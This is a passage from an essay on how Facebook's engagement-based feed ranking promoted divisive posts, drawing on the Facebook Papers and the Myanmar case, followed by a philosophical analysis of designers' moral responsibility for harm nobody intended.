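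The Meta researchers acknowledged a version of this problem, writing that "our design cannot speak to 'general equilibrium' effects", meaning the effects of changing the feed for everyone. Munger, who quotes them in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, complains that this leaves out what people most want to know. If a whole platform changed its ranking, posters could also adapt to the new rewards, an effect that experiments on scattered individuals largely miss.

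These objections explain why the true effect could be larger than the measured one, but they are not evidence that it is. A platform-wide change could also have a smaller effect than expected if hostile posters found ways around it, or if people who wanted hostile posts moved to another site.

Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source recommendation tools for Bluesky and related apps. It will let people use such rankers on their phones and for as long as they like, which the experiment could not do. But people who choose a calmer feed probably differ from those who don't, so researchers will still need to assign some feeds at random to measure their effects.

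## What Facebook knew about its own ranking

Outsiders know more about Facebook's research on its own feed than about any other platform's. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave US regulators and Congress a large collection of internal documents, which journalists named the Facebook Papers. They help show what people at the company believed about its ranking, and when. The company, which renamed itself Meta that October, says reporters quoted the documents selectively.

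Many of the papers are posts by individual employees on an internal network, which the company had not endorsed. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of the integrity staff, who worked on reducing harmful content, warns that some of these posts were much more credible than others. Readers often can't tell which ones, because the published copies hide the authors' names and job titles.

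### Warnings before the change

Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, described a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook. She found extremist content thriving in more than a third of the platform's large German political groups, and attributed 64% of all joins to extremist groups to Facebook's recommendation tools. Some of those people would presumably have found the groups anyway, so the tools probably caused less than 64% of the joins.

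In 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the feed's integrity team, tried to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts affected the ranking far more than someone who reacted to 15, and the most active accounts were also far more partisan than average. His team proposed limiting the spread of posts that these users disproportionately favored.

Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, and other executives objected to the change. According to people who heard him, Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that promoted its cookies too eagerly. He told reporters that he didn't remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved the change at a fifth of the proposed strength.

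A slide from a 2018 presentation to executives read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." A team called Common Ground proposed remedies, such as recommending a wider range of groups, and warned that these remedies might lower engagement. Kaplan called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", according to people familiar with his comments. The team later disbanded.

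### The change of January 2018

Facebook announced its new ranking as a way to help people talk to each other. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. Posts from friends and family would take priority over posts from publishers and businesses. Zuckerberg told his product teams to aim for "more meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content (Fortune, 2018). He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and said research had found that interacting with others was better for well-being than passively watching videos.

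The company also had a commercial motive. According to memos described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and people were writing fewer original posts. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. An employee gave both reasons in a training video, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". The two motives are compatible, but Zuckerberg presented the change to the public as a sacrifice.

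Staff had little more than a month to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 that explains their method. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, to predict how many new posts people would write in response. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what would keep them posting.

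| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 (Metz) or 30 (Hagey and Horwitz) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook multiplied these points by 0.5 if the two people's only connection was a shared group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. "What lovely news for you both" and "You people are ruining this country" would therefore each earn 30 points, or 9 between strangers. The lower score discouraged arguments and kindness among strangers equally. Jenna Burrell of the research organization Data & Society told Metz that the survey seemed not to have asked about the content of posts or comments.

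A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the change was not a "sea change", because the ranking already used likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had run three tests before the launch. The change worked commercially. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

Facebook responded within months where the new metric didn't work commercially. In April 2018 staff found that the metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September the company was using a mixture of interactions and video in 11 countries.

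### What staff found afterward

In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook's data scientists in surveys that the quality of their feeds had fallen. That fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its ranking rewarded BuzzFeed's most divisive posts. One was a list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti had a business interest in the ranking, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year.

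A Facebook researcher checked his complaint in November. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, as did posts linking to 13 other popular publishers and sites. The analysis shows that publishers had something to gain from provoking people, and the researcher predicted that some would do so. It does not prove that the January change caused the pattern, which could happen under any ranking.

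Other data scientists concluded that the problem came largely from the weight given to reshared posts. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Part of the formula, known as downstream MSI (for "meaningful social interactions"), ranked a post higher in someone's feed if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again.

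In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team blamed the new ranking for making its posts more negative. The team estimated that the negative share had risen from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

Public data only partly support the Polish complaint. An analysis for The Washington Post (2021) found that negative posts by major Polish parties were more likely to be among the most shared after 2018. Before then, a mix of positive and negative posts had done well. But Dominik Batorski, whose firm analyzes social media, found that the opposition party Civic Platform had turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and that the governing Law and Justice party's main page had become more positive after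 2018. He looked only at official pages, and much of the arguing took place elsewhere.

Politicians also have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own choices. Still, the parties were admitting something unflattering, and parties in several countries described the same incentive. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a later study of local US parties. The study found that by early 2019, total shares of Republican parties' posts had doubled relative to those of Democratic parties, although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers considered the ranking change a possible cause but could not confirm it without access to the algorithm.

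### Fixes that Facebook limited

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Staff then focused on downstream MSI, the part of the algorithm that ranked a post higher if it was predicted to draw comments and shares as it was reshared. In early tests, removing this factor for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

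Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other posts. She wrote afterward that he was open to testing it, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with" MSI, the metric that staff suspected of causing the harm.

The limited version also depended on software to recognize political and health posts, and that software worked poorly in many of the countries most at risk of violence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, gave this as a reason to test removing downstream MSI from all posts there, along with slowing fast-moving reshares and demoting deep ones. The trial was to last a month and cover 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, with a quarter of those users as a comparison group. These measures did not depend on a post's content, so staff did not need to judge individual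 posts or build a classifier for every language.

Facebook also held back other changes for fear of appearing biased. Facebook's staff had found more accounts and publishers on the US far right than on the far left, so even a rule against clickbait affected conservatives more. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote an August 2019 post saying that Facebook had decided against reducing low-quality news partly to avoid charges of anti-conservative bias. Facebook had earlier denied withholding changes because of their effect on any one party. Kaplan said that when he blocked proposals, he was trying to bring discipline and rigor to the process.

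### The angry reaction

Facebook took three years to stop rewarding anger directly. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces the weight of the angry emoji through Facebook's internal documents. From 2017, the emoji counted as much as five likes, the same as "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad". One employee warned early on that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press "angry" to show that they disliked something, although doing so prompted the software to show them more of it.

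In 2018, Facebook cut the ranking weight of each of its five emoji reactions to four times that of a like. The following year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. Staff proposed giving "angry" less weight than "love", but the company dropped the plan at the last minute because it would have meant treating emotions differently. Some employees thought this objection was valid, since anger can also help spread a protest against a corrupt government.

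In 2020 Facebook cut the ranking weight of every emoji reaction to 1.5 times that of a like, and that September it cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Staff had considered 0.5 instead, and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. Facebook changed several other weights at about the same time, so the change to "angry" may not explain all of these results.

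The angry emoji had little effect on the average post. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At five points each, the "angry" clicks would be worth about 2.1 billion points and the "love" clicks 55 billion. But the "angry" clicks were concentrated on the posts that staff most wanted to limit.

Demoting such posts did not always work either. When Facebook's software judged a post harmful, it could cut the post's score in half. A typical score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and a few posts scored as high as a billion. A post with a score that high would stay at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

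### Facebook's defense

Facebook denies that it ignored its researchers. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, called that allegation "just plain false". He argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so rejecting one doesn't show bad faith. Rosen (2020), in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, listed steps the company had taken, including fact-checking, demoting clickbait, and no longer recommending groups that repeatedly broke its rules. He said some of these steps had reduced revenue.

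Rosen also listed the January 2018 change among the measures to minimize divisive news, more than a year after data scientists had flagged its side effects on politics and news. Rosen and the data scientists could both be right, because the change reduced the amount of news in people's feeds but may have favored the angriest news that remained.

The company's broadest defense concerns polarization in society. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an October 2021 memo to staff, points out that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media and has fallen in several countries where social media is popular. It adds that polarizing posts also circulate on messaging apps without ranking. Facebook (2021) said political content made up 6% of what people saw at the height of the 2020 election campaign.

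These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization. The staff who studied the 2018 change mostly made a narrower claim, that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to be more hostile. A feed can do that even if it is a minor cause of national trends. Also, 6% of what people see may be most of what they see from politicians.

Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to accuse Facebook of deliberately promoting anger for profit because, he said, advertisers don't want their ads next to angry posts. One internal experiment also complicates the claim that Facebook ranked posts for profit. Advertising revenue jumped when researchers gave some users a chronological feed, perhaps because people scrolled further to find something interesting. However, an employee had argued in a 2018 presentation that use of the site falls immediately without ranking,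 according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. A company that wants people to return for years might therefore keep ranking even if it reduced revenue in the short term.

In the documents described here, executives accepted some risk of more division to protect engagement or avoid political trouble, but none is recorded as wanting it. In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

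### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. They killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. For most people online in Myanmar, Facebook was effectively the internet, and accounts linked to the military and to Buddhist nationalists had filled it with hatred of the Rohingya. Facebook's ranking already favored posts that drew reactions, comments and shares before the January 2018 change, which came too late to have contributed to the attacks.

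A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that social media had played a "significant" role in the atrocities in Myanmar. It called Facebook a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", a phrase quoted in Gaynrd's *Gizmodo Becomes First News Outlet To Make the Facebook Papers Public*. The phrase describes how people used the platform and does not establish what its ranking contributed. The mission also asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts and messages had led to violence and discrimination.

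Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, whose consultants visited Myanmar twice, spoke to about 60 people there and interviewed Facebook employees. In BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), they wrote that a minority of users were exploiting the platform to incite violence, and that Facebook could not solve the problem alone. Their key recommendations included research into how hate speech spread in Myanmar, which suggests that they did not consider ranking's role in spreading it settled. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticized them for sidestepping difficult questions that the UN mission had raised.

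In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) reports that Facebook accepted it had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence. Facebook responded mainly by finding and removing posts. It reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018 (Facebook, 2018).

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes the strongest accusation, that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" incitement against the Rohingya and that the company substantially contributed to the harm. The accusation combines two separate failures, and the evidence for one is much better than for the other.

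Facebook's first failure was leaving hateful posts up. Between 2012 and 2017, activists repeatedly warned the company, in some cases at its California headquarters, that it risked contributing to mass violence. In July 2014, when Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, a false rape accusation on the platform set off deadly riots in Mandalay. The UN mission repeatedly reported a post that had drawn calls to kill a human rights defender, and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective". A chronological feed would have carried the same posts, so this failure did not depend on how Facebook ranked them.

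The second failure, promoting such posts, is harder to establish. Amnesty relies largely on internal research about Facebook in general, including Lee's 2016 presentation. Its evidence from Myanmar includes a Facebook-supported campaign in which users could put stickers with peaceful messages on hateful posts. An activist who promoted the campaign said the software counted each sticker as engagement and showed the posts to more people. This account is plausible, but it comes from one participant and includes no figures.

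More direct evidence concerns a video linked to Wirathu, a nationalist monk known for preaching against Muslims. According to Fortune (2022), an internal investigation found that more than 70% of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it after another video, so most viewers had not gone looking for it. But the investigation seems to have come after Facebook banned Wirathu in 2018, so it shows what the recommendations could do, not what they did in 2017.

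Trials in other countries support the same conclusion. Employees said that demoting deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia reduced inflammatory content. Ranking could therefore change how much of it people saw in countries at risk of violence, and it probably spread hatred in Myanmar further than a neutral ordering would have. Nobody outside the company can say how much further, because that would require records of whether the hateful posts people saw before and during the attacks came from accounts they followed, came from friends or were chosen by the software. When Amnesty asked what Facebook had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from amplifying hatred, Meta said its investments since then had been significant but declined to discuss the earlier period because of pending lawsuits.

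### Who knew what, and when

| Date | What people knew or believed | Who | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017 | Facebook risked contributing to mass violence in Myanmar | Activists, who told the company | Little; it had one Burmese-speaking moderator in mid-2014 |
| 2016 | Recommendation tools led to 64% of joins to extremist groups | A company researcher | Declined to say how it had responded |
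| 2017 | Hyperactive, partisan users had outsized influence on ranking | Integrity team, Kaplan, Zuckerberg | Adopted the proposed limit at a fifth of its strength |
| Late 2017 | Comments, likes and reshares were falling | Feed staff | Introduced "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018 |
| August–November 2018 | Facebook had done too little about incitement in Myanmar | UN mission, BSR, Facebook itself | Banned military leaders and removed more hate speech |
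| November 2018 | Posts with more negative comments got more clicks | A company researcher | No known immediate change to the ranking |
| April 2019 | Parties in Europe and Asia said the ranking rewarded attacks | Company researchers | No known immediate change to the weights |
| 2019 | Angry reactions were more common on toxic and false posts | Data scientists | Created a demotion for unusually angry posts, but rejected a lower weight |
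| Spring 2020 | Downstream MSI helped to spread false content | Integrity staff, Zuckerberg | Removed it for political and health posts and limited wider use |
| September 2020 | Users disliked getting angry reactions to their posts | Company researchers | Set the weight of "angry" to zero |
| August 2021 | For political posts, the costs of engagement signals outweighed the benefits | Feed executives | Expanded tests that gave those signals less weight |

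## Moral responsibility for harm that nobody intended

People can be to blame for harm they intended, harm they knew they were doing, risks they chose to ignore, and risks they should have noticed. If a company whose feed promotes divisive posts never aimed to divide people, this clears it only of doing harm on purpose.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Causing harm is not enough to deserve blame. In *The Ethics of Social Media*, Howard (2024) gives the example of a taxi driver who takes a passenger to a nightclub, where the passenger kills someone in a fight. The driver contributed to the death but could not have foreseen it.

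The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states' criminal laws, defines four states of mind that make someone culpable. The table applies them to an imaginary manager who raises the weight of replies in a feed's ranking score.

| State of mind | Definition | The manager |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to cause the result | Wants people to fight |
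| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the result will follow | Wants replies, and is practically certain that hostility will rise too |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Has read a warning that hostility may rise, and goes ahead without checking |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | Never asks which posts draw replies |

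Here, intending harm means having it as a purpose, either as the final goal or as a means to something else. Foreseeing harm means expecting it, whether or not one wants it. For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would act. Setting a weight is not a crime, and smaller lapses can deserve moral blame, but the distinctions are useful outside court. Even if the manager convincingly denies that harm was the purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence remain possible.

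Most people use "intentionally" more broadly. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked people in a Manhattan park about a chairman who hears that a profitable program will harm the environment, says he cares only about profit and not the environment, and approves it. In this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. In another, the program would help the environment and he cared just as little, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with 2,295 randomly selected people in Germany and found a wider gap, 90.5% against 7.5%.

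A critic and a company may agree about what the company's executives wanted but disagree about whether its platform divides people deliberately. The critic may be using "deliberately" more broadly, to include harm that nobody wanted. Philosophers disagree about whether this usage is a mistake.

### Whether double effect could excuse a designer

The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defense, is the best-known account of when people may cause harm they foresee but do not intend. In the standard example, one bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while another attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine hold that the first bomber acts wrongly but the second may be justified.

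The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes four conditions from Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation. The act must be good or at least indifferent in itself. The person must intend only the good effect. The harm must not be the means to the good effect. There must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the harm. The encyclopedia suggests a further condition, that the person try to minimize the harm and consider less harmful alternatives.

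Ranking posts by predicted replies is not wrong in itself, and a company may well intend only the replies. It is harder to say whether division is a means of getting them. One test is whether the plan would still work if the harm did not occur. The second bomber would succeed even if every civilian were away. Similarly, a platform would earn just as much if people replied to insults without coming to dislike the other side, so by this test lasting division is a side effect.

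The reader's anger at the moment of replying is different, because many readers would not reply without it. If a company knows this and keeps a high reply weight for that reason, it is using anger as a means. A harm can be so close to the means that it seems artificial to call it a side effect, which critics of double effect call the problem of closeness. Anger at an insulting politician is arguably very close to hostility toward the politician's party.

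The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a different test, which asks whether someone deliberately involves the victims in a plan that depends on their involvement, even if harming them doesn't help the plan. By this standard, a platform directly harms the users it provokes, because it needs their reactions, and justifying this harm requires a larger benefit than justifying indirect harm. It only indirectly harms people who are targeted by posts but never use the platform, such as a Rohingya villager without a phone, who might suffer far more than any user. Quinn's distinction helps explain why provoking users is objectionable, but it is a poor guide to whose harm matters most.

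The proportionality condition requires comparing a provocative feed with a calmer one. Feeds help people find news, friends and customers, but a calmer feed could provide most of these benefits too, so the extra benefit of the more provocative ranking has to justify its extra harm. The encyclopedia gives a similar example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor relieves the pain and doesn't intend the death, but nobody would accept this as a justification.

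The condition about alternatives is the most demanding for platforms. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that people who cause foreseen harm must accept some risk or give up some benefit to reduce it. A company fails this condition, whatever it intended, if it tests a less divisive ranking, finds that it would lose little by adopting it, and rejects it anyway. Double effect can therefore excuse designers only if they had no reasonable alternative.

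### The argument for holding designers responsible

The argument against the designers of a divisive feed does not depend on intention. "Designers" here means everyone with real authority over the objective, including executives as well as engineers. The argument has four premises:

1. The designers chose what the feed maximizes.
2. They could foresee that this objective would promote divisive posts and do harm, or they learned of it by a certain date.
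3. A less harmful option was available at a cost they could bear.
4. They kept the objective anyway.

If all four are true, the designers are responsible for the harm that the other option would have avoided. Their responsibility starts from when they knew or should have known, plus a reasonable time to make the change. They are not responsible for all the hostility on the platform. Suppose 12% of the posts people see are hostile, and an affordable change would have reduced this to 10%. The designers are responsible for the effects of the extra two percentage points.

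Howard reaches a similar conclusion about posts that are wrong in themselves, such as incitement to violence. He argues that a company is complicit if it wrongly and foreseeably contributes to what its users do, even if it does not share their aims. An arms dealer who sells to a tyrant is complicit in the killings without wanting anyone dead. Promoting a post increases the company's contribution, just as selling a larger weapon increases the dealer's. The company's duty to prevent harm has limits. The owner of a parking garage should install lights to deter crime but need not close the garage to prevent every crime, partly because the public would lose somewhere to park.

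Many divisive posts are harder to judge because no single one seems wrong. Howard's examples include calling political opponents a bunch of traitors. He suggests that one such insult probably wrongs nobody, but a wave of them may coarsen public debate and gradually weaken people's inhibitions against violence. If the company had reason to expect that software would combine users' remarks into a wave, and the users did not, then only the company did wrong. Howard offers this as a conjecture, and it depends on evidence about the effects of such waves.

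### Users choose what they click

Users can seem responsible for what appears in their feeds. An algorithm that shows gardening posts to people who reply to gardeners will, by the same rule, show more insults to someone who answers every insult, so that person has in a sense asked for them. On this view, the hostility comes from users, because the designers chose only a neutral rule.

But the designers also chose how to interpret users' behavior. X's staff, for example, made a reply count for more than a like, and few users could have known this when they replied.

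The objection also assumes that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that any share given to users reduces the company's. Howard disagrees, arguing that a gunman is fully responsible for a shooting, but that this does not excuse a manufacturer who failed to take reasonable precautions. Similarly, users are to blame for writing or spreading abuse, but the designers may also be to blame for promoting it.

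### Feeds mirror society, and their effects are small

Companies can say that the hostility in a feed comes from society and would exist without them, and much of it would. However, ranked feeds have shown people more contentious posts than chronological ones, so they do more than reflect existing hostility. A company might reply that a chronological feed isn't neutral either, and Howard agrees that any baseline is somewhat arbitrary. The four-premise argument avoids this problem because it compares the feed with another the company could have offered, and neither has to be neutral.

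The small size of the measured effects is a more serious objection. Suppose a ranking system makes each of 100 million people feel one degree colder toward the other party on a 100-degree scale. Someone who did this to one neighbor would hardly deserve blame. But the platform does it to all 100 million with one decision, and it seems wrong to judge that decision as if it affected only one person.

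Philosophers disagree about whether many tiny harms can add up to a serious one. Here the answer may depend on facts the experiments do not settle, such as how unevenly the effects are spread. Small effects therefore weaken the argument without defeating it. They limit how much a company must sacrifice to avoid them, but it could still be obliged to make changes that require little sacrifice. Where mass violence is a real risk, as it was in Myanmar, a company should be willing to give up much more, even if it is uncertain how much its ranking contributes.

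### Competition punishes the firm that changes first

A company may be unable to afford a better feed unless its competitors adopt one too. Suppose two platforms would each lose $200 million a year if both adopted a calmer ranking, but either would lose $2 billion by acting alone, because some of its users would leave for the other. An executive might want the change and still judge that acting alone would ruin the company.

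This is a good reason to blame the executive less for not making the whole change, but it does not excuse a refusal to look for cheaper changes. The alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge hardly changed how long people spent on the platforms. Time spent is not the same as revenue, but this result puts the burden on a company to show that every improvement is too expensive. The objection is also a reason for companies to support rules that would bind their competitors, and a company that raises it while lobbying against such rules sounds less sincere.

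*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines two related excuses. People in organizations often say that if they had not done something, someone else would have. If this excuse worked for one person, it would work for each possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. Officials also say that they had no choice, when they usually mean that they disliked all the options. Aristotle's example was a captain in a storm who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, and we should judge his choice by the options he had.

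### Deciding what is harmful is political

A company that demotes divisive posts has to decide which posts are divisive, and many people would not trust a few executives to do this for billions of users. A company could argue that it avoids taking sides by keeping an engagement objective.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer goes further, arguing that large platforms have become public forums and so have a moral duty to respect free expression much as a state does. Howard replies that almost everyone accepts platform rules against spam and pornography, which a state could not simply ban. He adds that newspapers also host public debate while deciding what deserves attention. Platforms also cannot imprison anyone, so some of the reasons for restraining states do not apply to them.

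An engagement objective benefits people who are good at provoking replies, so keeping it is not neutral. But the worry about executives' power is justified, and it affects which remedies are best. A company can reduce the weight of replies or limit long chains of reshares without anyone judging whether a post is hostile. These changes will also affect some political groups more than others, but the company can publish the rules and apply them to everyone. Howard suggests that if speech does harm only in large amounts, it may be enough to stop promoting it and leave it available to people who look for it.

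### The problem of many hands

Even if a company is at fault, it can be hard to say who in it is to blame. This is the problem of many hands, the subject of Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). For a feed, one team trains the model, another sets the weights, a third runs the tests, executives decide which results count as success, and users write the posts.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in 1996, as one of four barriers to holding anyone accountable. The other three were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies owning software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, argues that machine learning makes these barriers harder to overcome. Developers build on models and tools from other companies, and they can present harmful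 errors as an unavoidable part of statistics. That excuse doesn't fit divisive ranking well, because ranking can be divisive without any error.

Thompson answers by describing the outcome more precisely. No one person caused all the damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but it is easier to identify who failed to take the usual safety precautions while drilling the well. Likewise, no employee of a platform caused a nation's polarization, but someone decided to launch a new ranking weight without checking what it would promote. Thompson holds that ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and that executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that exact mistake, if mistakes of that kind were probable.

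Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that can arise when many people contribute to an outcome. In a responsibility void, no contributor is responsible for the outcome. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Feeds seem more likely to fragment responsibility than to create a void. The people who set the weights are responsible for the trade-off between likes and replies, and the people who set the teams' targets are responsible for making replies the measure of success. A void is still possible if each team reasonably believed that another was checking for harm.

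Thompson accepts that the damage may exceed what individuals can be blamed for. He therefore recommends giving named people the job of finding and correcting flaws in the organization, so that it will be clear whom to blame next time. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, but insiders know the most and may be less independent. Facebook's integrity staff knew a lot about its ranking, but they needed approval from executives who were also protecting engagement.

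Blaming individuals may lead employees who fear punishment to stop writing down what they find. But Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, warns that avoiding individual blame is also a mistake. The commission on the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to blame individuals and named a "failure of imagination" among the main causes, which left reformers with little idea of which jobs to redesign.

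### The responsibility gap

With learning systems, there might be nobody to blame even in a one-person company. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. If a machine works as specified, we usually hold its operator responsible, and if it is faulty, we hold the manufacturer responsible. But a machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither could predict. Matthias imagines an elevator that has taught itself to reduce average waiting times and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, so she misses an important meeting. He concludes that nobody can justly be blamed for what the elevator did.

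Matthias's argument applies better to single events than to patterns. X's engineers cannot predict which post a given person will see first tomorrow, but they can measure whether a higher reply weight makes hostile posts more common. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it does not rule out errors in particular cases. That may be reasonable for one stranded passenger, but statistical knowledge is what matters when the complaint is that a feed shows too many hostile posts overall.

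Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling learning elevators without warning of their dangers, though he adds that there may be no safe alternative. A case against a feed's designers can likewise rest on their decision to deploy the system and keep it running. They do have alternatives, and they can adjust the weights by hand without understanding everything inside the model.

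*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places Matthias among the "fatalists", who think the responsibility gap cannot be closed, and lists several constructive responses. Daniel Tigard emphasizes forward-looking responsibility for putting things right. Trystan Goetze argues that people who are not at fault can still owe a response for what their systems do, because they are morally entangled with those systems. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. For feeds, the gap in public accountability is probably the widest, because outsiders cannot see the tests a company uses to make its decisions.

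According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), the usual rule of blaming the operator fails for autonomous AI because there may be no human operator. A recommendation feed is operated by a company, so the gap in responsibility is much narrower. It would widen if a system trained on long-run engagement learned to influence users in a way that nobody had anticipated or tested for. Even then, the company would be excused only until it had a fair chance to discover the problem.

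### Whether calling a feed AI moves blame away from people

Cooper and colleagues worry that describing software as intelligent implies that it acts for itself, which lets people use it as a scapegoat. They repeat Nissenbaum's comparison with a bullet, which plays a causal role in a shooting but has no intentions. They also criticize the phrase "accountable algorithms" for putting the obligation on the software instead of its developers, owners and operators.

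*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reviews research in which people assign some responsibility to AI systems, though less than to humans. If people subtracted the software's share from the company's, the company would be held less responsible than it should be. Even then, the word "AI" would not necessarily be the cause, since people could just as easily blame "the algorithm" or "the system". Calling the software AI can also attract regulators' attention, which makes it harder for a company to avoid questions.

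Some philosophers want to divide responsibility between people and software. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes this idea and the objection that AI systems lack properties that accountability would require, such as consciousness. Blaming a ranking formula would achieve little, because it cannot regret anything, explain itself or compensate anyone.

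How a sentence describes the events probably matters more than whether it contains the word "AI". "The AI promoted an insult" leaves out everyone who made a decision. "The company's software, which staff had set to count a reply as ten likes, put an insult first" shows whom to question.

### Five cases

A hypothetical engineer at a social network builds a model in 2012 to predict clicks. No one has studied its effect on hostility, and the engineer has no reason to suspect one. The engineer helps cause whatever harm follows but is not to blame for it. Real engineers at the time did have some warning that measures can fail, since Goodhart's law was decades old, but that general warning did not mention political hatred. If the engineer learns of the harm in 2018 and still works on the feed, leaving the model alone would be blameworthy. The engineer should then report the problem and help correct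 it, as Goetze's idea of entanglement suggests.

Suppose an executive receives an internal study finding that the ranking promotes hostile posts, along with a proposed fix that would slightly reduce engagement. Rejecting the fix only to protect engagement looks reckless, or, if the study leaves little doubt, like knowingly causing harm. Most people in Knobe's experiment would probably also call the harm intentional, though the chairman in that experiment openly said he did not care about the harm, and real executives rarely say that. Rejecting the fix could be reasonable if the study was weak or the fix would do other damage, but the executive should then order a better study or look for another fix. An executive who avoids reading such studies to be able to deny knowing about them is no less responsible.

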